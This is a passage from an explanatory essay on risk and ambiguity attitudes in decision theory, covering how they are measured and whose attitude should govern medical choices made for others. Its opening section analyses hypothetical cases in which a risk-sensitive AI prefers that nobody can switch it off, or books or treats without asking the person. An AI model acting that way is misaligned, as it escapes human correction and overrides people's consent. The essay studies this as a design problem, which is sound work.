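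Neth's argument applies only when the person's answer leaves the outcome uncertain, as real answers usually do. Suppose the AI is sure how much the patient values medication but not whether they would be glad to have had surgery. As in the free test, it expects a "yes" with probability 0.6, and a "yes" would be right 75% of the time and a "no" 62.5% of the time. An AI that maximised expected utility would ask. An AI that used the patient's r would give the medication without asking, although it would ask if the patient's answers were perfectly reliable.

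This AI at least errs toward the safe treatment. But in other cases, such as when a machine is already keeping a patient stable, continuing might be the safe option and shutting down the risky one. With the same numbers, the AI would then prefer that nobody be able to switch it off. Aversion to ambiguity can also lead an AI to take the riskier option. In the marker example, the maxmin AI operates without testing because it foresees that either result would make it too cautious to operate.

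Neth's other argument applies even to expected utility maximisers. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's utility to Alice could be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If she has a chance ε of saying the opposite of what she wants, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then overrule her. But deferring means giving up that option, so valuing information doesn't guarantee deference.

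A risk-averse Rob would tolerate more mistakes. With r(p) = p², it would keep asking until the chance of a wrong answer reached about 2%, because booking without permission is now riskier. So risk aversion can make an AI more or less willing to defer, depending on which option is safer.

A person's answers can also mislead an AI about their values when the two hold different beliefs. A patient who thinks surgery has a 0.4 chance of success may refuse it, but would accept if they believed the AI's forecast of 0.6. The AI should therefore share its forecast before it treats the refusal as evidence about the patient's values. However, an AI may defer less often to a person who knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which this happens even though the AI and the person follow the best joint policy.

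Building only AIs that maximise expected utility would avoid the trouble with risk and ambiguity. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want their AIs to be too. It would be a significant drawback if they couldn't have such AIs.

### Can the AI keep the attitude and still ask?

*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak 2010) defends people who refuse evidence when the risk that it will mislead them outweighs the likely gain. This shows that the cautious patient needn't be making a mistake, and that an AI which skips the test may be serving them faithfully. The defence is less reassuring when the missing information is about the patient's own wishes. A patient who refuses a test has made their own decision, but an AI that doesn't ask what they want takes away their chance to correct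 the AI. Giving the AI a separate goal of accurate beliefs wouldn't necessarily help. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be right even for the sake of accuracy.

Another reply is to commit the AI to a plan. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, points out that evidence gives a person more plans to choose from, since they can let their action depend on what they learn. If they are sure to carry out whichever plan looks best beforehand, more evidence can't make them worse off by their present standards. This holds for most rivals to expected utility, including Buchak's theory. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to a plan one no longer prefers, but a designer could build the commitment into an AI.

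For the patient with r(p) = p², however, the best plan is to take the medication whatever the test shows. An AI bound to that plan would have no reason to refuse the test, but it would ignore the result. In the marker example, it would also do the test and then operate regardless, which is worth 60. Binding therefore makes the AI willing to listen, but not to change course. It helps even less with an off switch, because the AI can't ignore a working switch the way it can ignore advice.

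The remaining reply is to apply the attitude only to the final choice. The AI would use r to value the best treatment after each test result, then take an ordinary average over the results. The test is then worth 0.6 × 56.25 + 0.4 × 50 = 53.75, more than 50, so the AI should order it. If the test is a question to the patient, the AI should ask it. For any convex r, such as p², free information never lowers a value calculated this way.

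However, this method makes the value of a gamble depend on when the uncertainty is resolved. If a single draw settled everything, the same chances of 100, 50 and 0 would still be worth only 46.25. The AI would also overvalue some information. If the patient had to have surgery anyway, it would give up as much as 3.4 units of utility for a test result that couldn't change the treatment. The problem reappears in reverse for an adventurous patient with r(p) = √p, for whom the AI would refuse the test because surgery is worth 77.5 without it and 76.5 with it. The method also doesn't help a maxmin patient with the marker test. Medication is the best choice after either result, so the average is still 50, compared with 60 for surgery without the test.

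## Can the attitude be measured, and is it a value or a mistake?

To keep a patient's caution while replacing their beliefs, an AI has to know how cautious they are. It can learn this only from the patient's answers and choices, which also depend on their utilities and beliefs. An AI that fails to separate the three can give bad advice even when its forecast is perfect. If the caution is a mistake, the better-informed AI may correct it, as it would a wrong guess about success rates. But if the caution is one of the patient's values, the AI has no more right to correct it than to correct their wish to live longer.

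### Caution recorded as utility

Health economists often measure how good a state of health is with the standard gamble, which asks people what chance of full health they would find equally good. Suppose the patient with r(p) = p² finds a chronic condition, X, as good as a 0.8 chance of full health and a 0.2 chance of the worst result. On a scale where full health is 100 and the worst result is 0, an analyst who assumes expected utility will record 80 for X. But this patient gives a 0.8 chance a weight of only 0.64, so X is worth 64 to them.

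The patient values a milder condition, Z, at 75. They must choose between having Z for certain and a treatment that is equally likely to result in X or full health.

| | True value to the patient | Analyst's value |
|---|---|---|
| Z for certain | 75 | 86.6 |
| Even chance of X or full health | 64 + 0.25 × 36 = 73 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100 = 90 |

The patient prefers Z, but the gamble scores higher on the analyst's figures because the analyst overstates the value of the gamble more than the value of Z. The analyst's figure for Z is also too high, since the patient would find Z only as good as a 0.866 chance of full health.

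The error matters even when the outcome is certain. A guaranteed cure for X is worth 36 to this patient, but only 20 by the analyst's figures. A hospital that used those figures to set priorities would undervalue the cure.

Clatterbuck and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping caution out of utilities. Kate, who books the safe restaurant, prefers the food at the risky one. They compare her with Tate, who has no aversion to risk but dislikes the risky restaurant's food. An assistant that explained both choices by utility alone could assign them the same utilities. If the risky restaurant then began to take reservations, only Kate would want to go, but the assistant could not tell them apart.

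### Methods that keep them apart

The trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996, measures utility without assuming anything about the risk function. It uses the same kind of comparison as Buchak's theorem. Suppose a fair coin decides how long the patient lives. The first option gives 10 years on heads and 3 on tails. The second gives 2 years on tails, and the patient says how many years it must give on heads for the two options to be equally good. A patient who values every year equally and has r(p) = p² gives heads a weight of 0.25 and tails 0.75, so they need three extra years on heads to make up for the one lost on tails, and they answer 13. If the first option gives 13 years on heads instead of 10, their answer becomes 16.

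Going from 10 years to 13 is worth as much to the patient as going from 13 to 16, because each step makes up for the same loss. An expected utility maximiser who values every year equally would answer 11 and then 12. Those steps are shorter but also equal, so the method correctly shows that both people value every year equally. If later years counted for less, the second step would be longer than the first.

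Once the analyst knows how the patient values years, the analyst can value X without a gamble, for instance by asking how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with X. If the answer is 6.4, X is worth 64. The patient's answer to the standard gamble then shows how cautious they are, since r(0.8) must be 0.64. The weakness of the trade-off method is that each question builds on the last answer, so a careless answer of 13 also distorts the next answer, 16.

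An AI that learns from a patient's past decisions also needs to know what the patient believed at the time. A patient who once refused an operation may have been cautious, or may have thought it would fail. One way to measure beliefs is to pay people for accurate probabilities using a scoring rule. Under a common rule, someone who reports a probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Reporting their real probability gives them the highest average payment. But a patient with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally does best to report 0.64 when they believe 0.8. If they believe 0.6, they do best to report 0.5, which pays the same whether or not the event happens.

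Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed correcting such reports by first having the person report, under the same rule, on events with known probabilities. If a person reports 0.64 when the known probability is 0.8, their report of 0.64 for surgery probably reflects a belief of 0.8. The correction can't undo every distortion, because this patient would report 0.5 for any belief between about 0.29 and 0.71, which includes both the patient's guess of 0.4 and the AI's 0.6.

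Paying in lottery tickets avoids the problem. Every ticket gives a chance of the same prize, so the curve of the person's utility for money no longer matters. A risk function r doesn't matter either if the person combines all the chances into one overall chance, because r never decreases as the chance of winning rises. Schmidt uses tickets for this reason in the bets that measure a range of beliefs.

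In the simplest version of those bets, a person chooses between a chance q of the prize if surgery succeeds, a chance 1 − q if it fails, and a chance q × (1 − q) whatever happens. Suppose q is 0.4 for the maxmin patient whose probability of success ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. In the worst case, the bet on success wins with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the bet on failure with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The third option always wins with probability 0.24, so the patient chooses it. They will choose it whenever 1 − q lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the same range as their probability of success. A patient who follows the smooth model instead will choose the third option over a narrower range than the one they have in mind, though the gap can shrink as the prize becomes more valuable.

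A matching probability is the known chance of a prize that a person finds as good as a bet on an uncertain event. Wakker used such comparisons to separate the belief part of a decision weight from the risk part. Schmidt describes a later method, by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, that measures attitude to ambiguity without finding out what the person believes. It needs three possible results, such as full recovery, partial recovery and none. The person gives a matching probability for each result and for each pair of results. If these were ordinary probabilities, the single results would average 1/3 and the pairs 2/3, whichever result the person thought most likely. If the averages are instead 0.28 and 0.58, their sum is 0.86, and the 0.14 shortfall from 1 measures the person's aversion to ambiguity. But Clara and David make the same choices and would get the same score, so this method can't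 tell them apart either.

### How reliable are the answers?

In theory, these methods work for someone whose answers are consistent, but people's answers often aren't. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on a 2014 review by Holt and Laury, who found little correlation between the risk attitudes that people show in different tasks. Even which people appear most cautious depends on the method used. People also behave differently when choosing between two gambles than when putting a price on each one.

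Hypothetical questions also make the attitude hard to measure. In Holt and Laury's experiments, people were more cautious when they would really receive the winnings. Larger stakes made them more cautious when the money was real, but made little difference when it was imaginary. An AI can't give patients the years of life it asks about, so its questions about surgery will nearly always be hypothetical, and it will probably underestimate patients' caution.

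Asking people how willing they are to take risks seems to work surprisingly well. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans, and the answers predicted how much risk people took in experiments with real payoffs. People's willingness to take risks in one part of life, such as health, driving or money, correlated at about 0.5 with their willingness in another, and a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation. An AI could therefore easily misjudge a patient's attitude to surgery if it inferred it from their investments.

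Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into a few broad classes. In their illustration, the most cautious travellers arrive six hours before an international flight and the most daring one hour before. An assistant can then adjust a person's class separately for each kind of decision as it observes what they do.

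For many decisions, a rough measure like this would be enough. Suppose a patient's risk function is r(p) = p^k, where a larger k means more caution. If surgery has a 0.6 chance of success, the choice depends only on whether k is above about 1.36, and if the chance is 0.8, only on whether k is above about 3.1. A precise figure matters only when the patient's k is near the threshold. However, someone still has to decide how to convert a rating such as 3 out of 10 into a value of k.

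Ambiguity aversion is also harder to measure because some people become less averse as they become better off. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) summarises experiments by Baillon and Lætitia Placido in which roughly 40% of participants became less averse in this way and another 40% kept the same aversion. The maxmin rule with a fixed set of probabilities fits only people whose aversion stays the same. Under that rule, adding 10 to the utility of every result raises surgery from 40 to 50 and medication from 50 to 60, so the gap stays the same. For people who become less averse, the gap would narrow. An AI that measured such a person's caution while they were well might underestimate it once they were seriously ill, although the experiments did not test that.

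### Caution when nothing is at risk

Inconsistent answers suggest that some measured caution may be confusion. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk and keeping everything else the same. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a "mirror", they received the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

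In the lotteries, the 184 participants in the main experiment behaved as people usually do. They undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and did the reverse for losses. They also gave possible losses more weight than equal gains. These patterns are the main evidence for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. But the same patterns appeared in the mirrors. The pattern for likely and unlikely prizes was 97% as strong as in the lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was 80% as strong. People who deviated more from the average value in lotteries also did so in mirrors. The correlation was 0.68, or 0.62 when Oprea counted only deviations in the usual directions. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors.

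Oprea concludes that much apparent caution comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth, and that policy makers should not treat such caution as a preference. Making the arithmetic easier had little effect, so Oprea suspects that people avoid the effort of even setting up the problem. Among students who could earn five times as much, the patterns were 82% and 54% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

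An AI could give the patient a similar test. Successful surgery adds twenty years, medication ten and failed surgery none. The mirror of surgery would be twelve years for certain, described as the average of 60 boxes containing twenty years and 40 containing none. The mirror is worth 60 to a patient who values every year equally. If they would still rather have ten years, they have made a mistake, and the AI should point it out. If they take the mirror but refuse surgery, that mistake can't explain their caution.

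The result could also fall in between. Suppose the patient values surgery at 36 and the mirror at 50, so they undervalue the mirror by 10. If the same error affects their view of surgery, the corrected value of surgery is 46, and they should still have medication. If they instead value the mirror at 40, the error is 20, the corrected value of surgery is 56, and they should have surgery. So showing that some of a patient's caution is a mistake doesn't justify ignoring all of it.

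Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* that Oprea's participants were confused about the experiment itself. Three quarters of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and this group chose plainly worse options far more often than participants in earlier studies. Among those who made no errors, the median valuation of the mirrors was at or near the correct amount, but that of the lotteries still showed the usual patterns.

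Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. Among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors still deviated in the usual directions, and people's deviations in mirrors still predicted their deviations in lotteries about as well. The two sides are partly describing different people. Among participants who understood the task, the typical one valued the mirrors correctly, but those who misvalued them tended to err in the way prospect theory describes. An AI advising one patient would need to know which kind of person the patient was, and it couldn't learn that from the median or the average.

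*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) went further by checking whether participants understood each choice. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30, with the sure amount a dollar above or below the gamble's average payoff. Someone who cared only about the average would choose the sure amount half the time, but participants chose it 76% of the time. In a riskless version, where a formula replaced the probability, they still chose the corresponding option 64% of the time, which seems to support Oprea.

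In other parts of the experiment, participants wrote down what each option would pay before choosing. In the riskless tasks, those who got this right chose the larger amount 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who got it wrong. In the risky tasks, people who described the options correctly still chose the safe one 75% of the time. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the riskless pattern becomes much weaker when people aren't confused, while caution about real gambles persists. The most anyone could win was $30, so a curved utility function can't easily explain this caution, which looks more like the attitude that Buchak's r describes.

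People were also more cautious when they were more confident. They chose the safe option 78% of the time when they rated their confidence at 50 or more out of 100, and 43% of the time when they rated it lower. Bernheim and colleagues warn against treating low confidence as a sign that the less cautious choices were mistakes, because many participants seemed unsure only about how the gamble would turn out.

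In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated part of the study with 206 participants and added a question. About three quarters of those who had mainly cited the unpredictable outcome said it made them unsure which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber think it remains open whether caution about small stakes is a mistake, and suggest that it may instead reflect people's imperfect information about which choice is best for them. In that case, an AI should help the patient think the choice through and then ask them again, rather than override their caution or treat their first answer as final.

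### Do people want to correct their choices?

Another test of whether a choice is a mistake is whether the person who made it agrees that it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. Six were standard axioms of choice, including independence, which the Allais choices violate. Another six were the opposites of these axioms. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each axiom and about 10% accepted each opposite.

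The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% broke it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck next showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and a choice they had made. Participants could change the choice, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

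Many people seem to regard their violations as mistakes, as Savage did with the Allais choices, but the figures combine six axioms, only some of which matter here. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) analysed the data for each axiom separately. They asked whether people were more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite, since some people may change an answer simply because an experimenter has drawn attention to it. They found a clear difference for only two axioms. One is transitivity, under which a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The other is that removing an option a person didn't choose shouldn't change their choice among the rest. A new experiment with 451 participants confirmed the result for this second axiom.

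There was no such difference for independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, people changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit independence and 31% to fit its opposite. This matters for the cautious patient because Buchak's theory gives up only independence. It gives every option a single value, so it satisfies both of the axioms that people wanted to restore. The revision experiments are therefore good evidence that people want to avoid some inconsistencies, but little evidence that they want to give up the kind of caution that r represents.

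They also don't prove that this caution is a considered value. Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence may be so complicated that people can't see they have broken it, even when someone points it out. Explaining the axiom more fully hasn't settled the matter. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people Savage's argument for independence in 1974, and Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the test fifty years later. In both studies, many people continued to break the axiom. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball instead break the axioms into steps small enough to be self-evident, then let people reconsider any choices that conflict with those steps.

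*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that all such tests involve some "education" or "preaching". If people keep breaking an axiom after they understand it, expected utility may be the wrong standard for them. If they come to accept it, the teaching may have been right or just persuasive. An AI that argued for independence before measuring a patient's risk function might find very little caution, and it couldn't be sure whether it had corrected a mistake or talked the patient out of a value. Showing the patient the arguments on both sides, as MacCrimmon did in 1968, would be safer.

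### Testing Ellsberg's choices

Slovic and Tversky also included Ellsberg's problem in their study, and arguments for Savage's axiom did little to change people's minds about it either.

Other experiments test for errors that a dislike of unclear odds could not explain. In one by Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus, a ball is drawn from an urn with an unknown mixture of two colours and put back, then a second is drawn. The person wins if the colours match. If a share x of the balls is red, the chance of a match is x² + (1 − x)², which is never below one half. Even the maxmin rule favours this bet over one with a known chance below one half. Yet 55% of participants preferred the known bet, avoiding ambiguity even though every possible mixture gave them a better chance. If the patient chose between treatments in this way, an AI that knew they wanted the best chance of recovery could fairly tell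 them that they were making a mistake.

Yoram Halevy compared Ellsberg's unknown urn with one whose mixture depended on a draw with known odds, so the overall chance of winning could be calculated. People who disliked the unknown urn tended to dislike the second urn too, which suggests that they were reacting partly to having two stages of chance.

The same comparison would help with the patient whose γ is 0.1. They should value surgery at 47 when nobody knows which success rate is right, but at 60 when a fair coin decides between 40% and 80%. If they say 47 both times, they may not have noticed that the coin gives them a 60% chance overall, so the AI should explain this and ask again. If they still say 47, they may care about the chances themselves, as Stefánsson and Bradley allow, in which case the AI would have no error to correct.

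## Whose attitude should govern a choice made for someone else?

Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023) describes two treatments for a life-threatening condition. The first is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. If every year counts equally, the second treatment loses 1.8 years on average, so a patient who maximises expected utility will choose it. A patient with the risk function r(p) = p² will choose the first, because they give the 90% chance of losing nothing a weight of only 0.81, which makes the gamble as bad as losing 3.4 years for certain.

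Both choices seem rational to Thoma. But suppose the patient is unconscious and a doctor has to choose. The doctor knows the patient's attitude to risk, agrees with them about the chances, and values each year as they do, but would take the gamble. An AI choosing for the patient would face the same question of whose attitude to risk should govern the choice, though philosophers have mostly discussed it for human decision-makers.

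Thoma sets out three possible answers. The doctor may be free to use any reasonable attitude, including their own. Everyone who chooses for others may have to use the same attitude, whatever the other person's attitude is. Or the doctor may have to defer to the patient. Intuition doesn't settle which answer is right. Buchak (2017) observes in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that we tend to defer to another person's attitude when we know it. The philosopher Luc Bovens finds it reasonable to be more cautious for other people than those people would be for themselves.

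### Deferring to the patient

Doctors widely accept that patients should decide how good or bad each possible result would be for them. Makins (2023) argues in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that the reasons for this apply equally to patients' attitudes to risk.

One reason is respect for autonomy. A doctor who chooses for an unconscious patient can still try to make the choice the patient would have made. This is why an advance directive, in which someone records their wishes about future treatment, carries legal weight even if the wishes seem unwise. A doctor who knows that the patient would have accepted the sure loss, and chooses the gamble anyway, is no longer trying to make the patient's choice.

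The other reason is the patient's own good. Some philosophers hold that people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. Others hold only that a person's preferences are good evidence of what is good for them, because each person is in the best position to judge that. On either view, Makins sees no reason to count preferences about outcomes but ignore preferences about risks.

Mogensen (2024) makes a related point about paternalism in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. People who override someone for that person's own good usually think they know better. A doctor who admits that a patient's caution is reasonable can't claim to know better, so replacing that caution with the doctor's own attitude to risk is even harder to justify.

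UK courts already take some account of patients' attitudes to risk. *Ten years on*, a 2026 review of the law on medical consent, explains that a risk which would matter to most people may not be material for a patient who is willing to run it. For example, a mother may accept the risks of a vaginal birth to herself and her baby because she greatly values giving birth that way. Her choice may show only how much she values that kind of birth, not her attitude to risk. A doctor can follow her stated choice without knowing whether it also reflects her attitude to risk, but a doctor who has to guess what an unconscious patient would have chosen needs to tell the patient's values and attitude to risk apart.

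### Extra caution for other people

Bovens appeals to the responsibility people feel when they choose for others. A doctor might refuse to let a patient lose 18 years "on my watch", even if the patient would have taken the chance.

Thoma doubts that Bovens's argument supports caution in particular. The doctor's distress at a bad result could count as a further bad outcome, but a doctor who took it into account would no longer be choosing purely for the patient. Bovens's point must therefore be that the attitude to risk is up to whoever makes the choice. But then a bold doctor is equally free to follow their own attitude, and might be unwilling to deny a badly off patient the chance of a decent life. So the argument seems to support letting choosers use any reasonable attitude, cautious or bold.

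Experiments give some support to the idea that people are more cautious when choosing for others. Pavel Atanasov's review, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people*, combined 28 comparisons from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. On average, people were slightly more cautious for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference rose to 0.33 when the choice involved possible losses, and there was no clear difference when people could only gain. Atanasov suggests that choosers care more about avoiding blame for losses than about getting credit for gains, which would mean that some of this caution protects the chooser rather than the patient.

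Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, reviewed studies in which people sometimes took more risk for others than for themselves and sometimes less. Thoma highlights their finding that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they chose for those others. This suggests that people don't generally defer to the other person's attitude. Of the three answers, only the freedom to use any reasonable attitude avoids implying that people regularly do wrong when they choose for others. This supports that answer only weakly, since people may well regularly do wrong.

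Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs’ risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients’*, asked 1,568 French general practitioners to rate their willingness to take risks in four areas of life. The doctors reported being less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own. Makins also cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their clinical decisions.

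In the usual experiment, choosing for someone else costs the chooser nothing, so a participant who doesn't care about the other person has no reason to choose carefully. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, made these choices costly. They found a sure sum and a lottery that a participant considered equally good for themselves, then asked how much money the participant would give up for another person to receive each one. Someone who would give up more for the sure sum is more cautious for others than for themselves. This was the most common pattern, although people varied widely and a significant fraction were selfish. When choices cost nothing, fewer people appeared to be more cautious for others.

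### One neutral attitude for everybody

Health policy often applies a single risk attitude to everyone. Analysts measure health in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health, and often recommend whatever gives the highest expected total. Thoma points out that if they measure the value of these years without using gambles, their method is risk-neutral, whatever the patients' own attitudes to risk.

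One argument for neutrality is that what matters is how well people's lives go. Suppose 10,000 unrelated patients face Thoma's choice. If they all accept the sure loss, they lose 20,000 years in total. If they all gamble, they lose about 18,000, and almost certainly fewer than 20,000. A health service that defers to cautious patients therefore gives up about 2,000 years of life. But about 1,000 of the patients who gamble lose 18 years each, and if all 10,000 have r(p) = p², they would all have refused the gamble.

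This argument is strongest for a policy maker who funds one treatment for everyone, because no individual patient would normally make that decision. Even then, many people think the state should stay neutral between different ideas of a good life, which might include how much to risk in pursuing one. The argument is weaker for a doctor with a single patient, because that patient will lose two years, 18 years or none. A cautious patient already knows that the gamble has the better average, so hearing it from the doctor gives them no new reason to take it.

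### Is caution just a way of choosing?

The case for deference depends partly on what kind of attitude caution is. If it is a desire about chances, as Stefánsson and Bradley think, a doctor who respects the patient's desires must respect it too. But in Buchak's theory, caution is only a way of pursuing what one wants. Makins considers the objection that a doctor might then have no more reason to adopt a patient's caution than to copy the patient's habit of choosing by instinct or by listing pros and cons, which nobody expects.

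Thoma imagines that the doctor gives the cautious patient the gamble and the patient is lucky, losing no years. If caution is a desire about chances, the patient still didn't get one thing they wanted, which was not to be exposed to the risk of the worst result. If caution is only a way of choosing, the patient got everything they wanted, and it is hard to see how the doctor failed them.

The second view is harder to accept when the patient is unlucky. A cautious patient who loses 18 years can complain that they would never have agreed to the risk, while a bolder patient with the same loss can't. Since both have lost the same number of years, the complaint must be about who had the right to take the risk. It therefore supports deferring to the patient's attitude to risk on grounds of autonomy, even if caution isn't a desire.

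Thoma also describes a shopper who always takes the left of two equally good lettuces. Someone who shops for them needn't follow this habit. The example shows that some ways of choosing don't deserve deference. Caution might still deserve it, because a cautious patient, unlike the indifferent shopper, cares very much which option they get. Thoma allows that caution could be an important part of someone's character, or something like a resolution about how to weigh good and bad chances.

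Makins answers the objection by pointing out that people can have desires about their caution even if caution isn't itself a desire. For example, someone might always be cautious about their health but wish they weren't, because they miss out on benefits they want. A habitual gambler might think their own risk-taking is foolish. Makins argues that doctors should defer to the attitude the patient endorses on reflection, which in both cases differs from the attitude the patient actually has.

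This refinement fits both of Makins's reasons for deference. Many philosophers think of autonomy as the ability to reflect on one's desires and act on those one accepts. And a smoker who is trying to quit doesn't seem better off for getting the cigarette they crave. The refinement also explains why lists seem different. Few patients care whether their doctor makes lists, but many care how much risk their doctor takes with them. If a patient did want a list, it would be reasonable for the doctor to make one.

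As Thoma notes, a cautious person might be happy for someone acting on their behalf to be less cautious. A doctor therefore needs to know both whether patients endorse their own caution and whether they want other people to apply it when choosing for them.

Several commentaries published with Makins's article question whether doctors could find out which attitude a patient endorses. Debrabander (2023), in *On the elusiveness of higher-order risk attitudes*, discusses patients who systematically make riskier choices than they think they should. A doctor who relied on such a patient's past choices would misjudge which attitude the patient endorses. Other commentators point out that patients may never have mentioned a wish to be more cautious, or may be unwilling to talk about it, and that doctors cannot ask a patient who is unconscious.

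They also ask where the reflection should stop. A patient might wish to be bolder but disapprove of that wish, perhaps because it comes from envy of a reckless friend. The doctor would then have to decide whether the wish or the disapproval counts. Another objection is that the refinement is more paternalistic than simple deference, because it recognises only preferences a person has reflected on. A doctor could dismiss a refusal by claiming that the patient hadn't thought about it properly.

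The charge of paternalism seems the most serious of these, but a doctor can largely avoid it by assuming that patients endorse their attitudes unless they indicate otherwise. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder might do so by saying that their dread of uncertainty is a symptom. The doctor would still assume that patients who have never thought about their caution endorse it.

### When nobody knows the patient's attitude

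Buchak adds a rule for cases where we don't know the other person's attitude to risk. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt their shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice will do nothing for a spasm but slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself. Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance, and that you would deserve criticism for choosing heat even if it worked.

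The rule is to use the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that no reasonable person could object that you took too great a risk. Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a reason to buy it. But if most people would choose heat for their own shoulder, that is no reason to choose it for the acquaintance when a sizeable minority would refuse it.

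Mogensen reports Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution as caring about five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. This makes r(1/2) equal to 1/6, so if r has the form p^k, k is about 2.6. In the choice between surgery and medication, a doctor at this limit would choose surgery only if its chance of success was above about 0.76. The patient with r(p) = p² is less cautious, since they care three times as much about the worse half.

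Thoma objects that Buchak's 2017 paper doesn't explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. Suppose surgery has a 0.75 chance of success. It is worth 75 to a patient who maximises expected utility and 56 to one with r(p) = p², so both would prefer it to medication, which is worth 50. Buchak's rule would give both medication, and the first patient especially seems to have a reasonable complaint. Lisa Hecht argues that taking a risk for someone can be permissible if it offers them a chance of a minimally decent life. Julian Jonker, by contrast, thinks people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason to be cautious on their behalf.

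Sometimes the cautious choice is to intervene. Makins imagines a doctor who can't tell whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling one. A treatment cures the disabling condition but has unpleasant side effects in either case. The cautious choice is to give the treatment, because withholding it might leave the patient disabled.

### From one patient to many

Buchak (2026) argued in a July talk that making a risky choice for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among many people. Buchak also proposed a general form for principles about taking risks for others, whether or not we know their attitudes to risk. Buchak (2017) explains the parallel. Surgery that gives one patient a 60% chance of a result worth 100, and otherwise 0, resembles a policy that gives 100 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. If we give extra weight to the people who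 get nothing, we will value the policy at less than its average of 60, just as a cautious patient values the surgery at less than 60. We can then see caution as fairness towards the patient's possible future selves, including those for whom the surgery fails.

Thoma sees two difficulties with defending the cautious default in this way. If fairness to possible selves requires caution, it is unclear why we should defer to a patient we know is willing to take risks. The defence also risks being circular. Buchak uses the default to work out what people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it, and concludes that the interests of the worse off should count for more, so the defence of the default can't assume that the worse off deserve extra weight.

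Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects Buchak's assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak relies on that assumption to answer John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism blurs the distinction between persons. Surgery differs from policy because the patient who loses if surgery fails is the one who might have gained, whereas a policy can make some people worse off for the benefit of others.

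Buchak also applies the cautious default to decisions that mainly affect future people, such as those about climate change, because nobody knows what attitudes they will have. Pettigrew has argued that a default of this kind could lead people who want to maximise total welfare to favour human extinction, since humanity's survival is a gamble that could go terribly wrong. Mogensen objects to extending the default from one person to many. In one of Mogensen's examples, Afryea and Beom-seok are equally rich, have the same risk function and both make the usual Allais choices. A draw from 100 tickets determines what each of them gets under two plans:

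| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Plan 1: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Plan 2: Afryea | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Plan 2: Beom-seok | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

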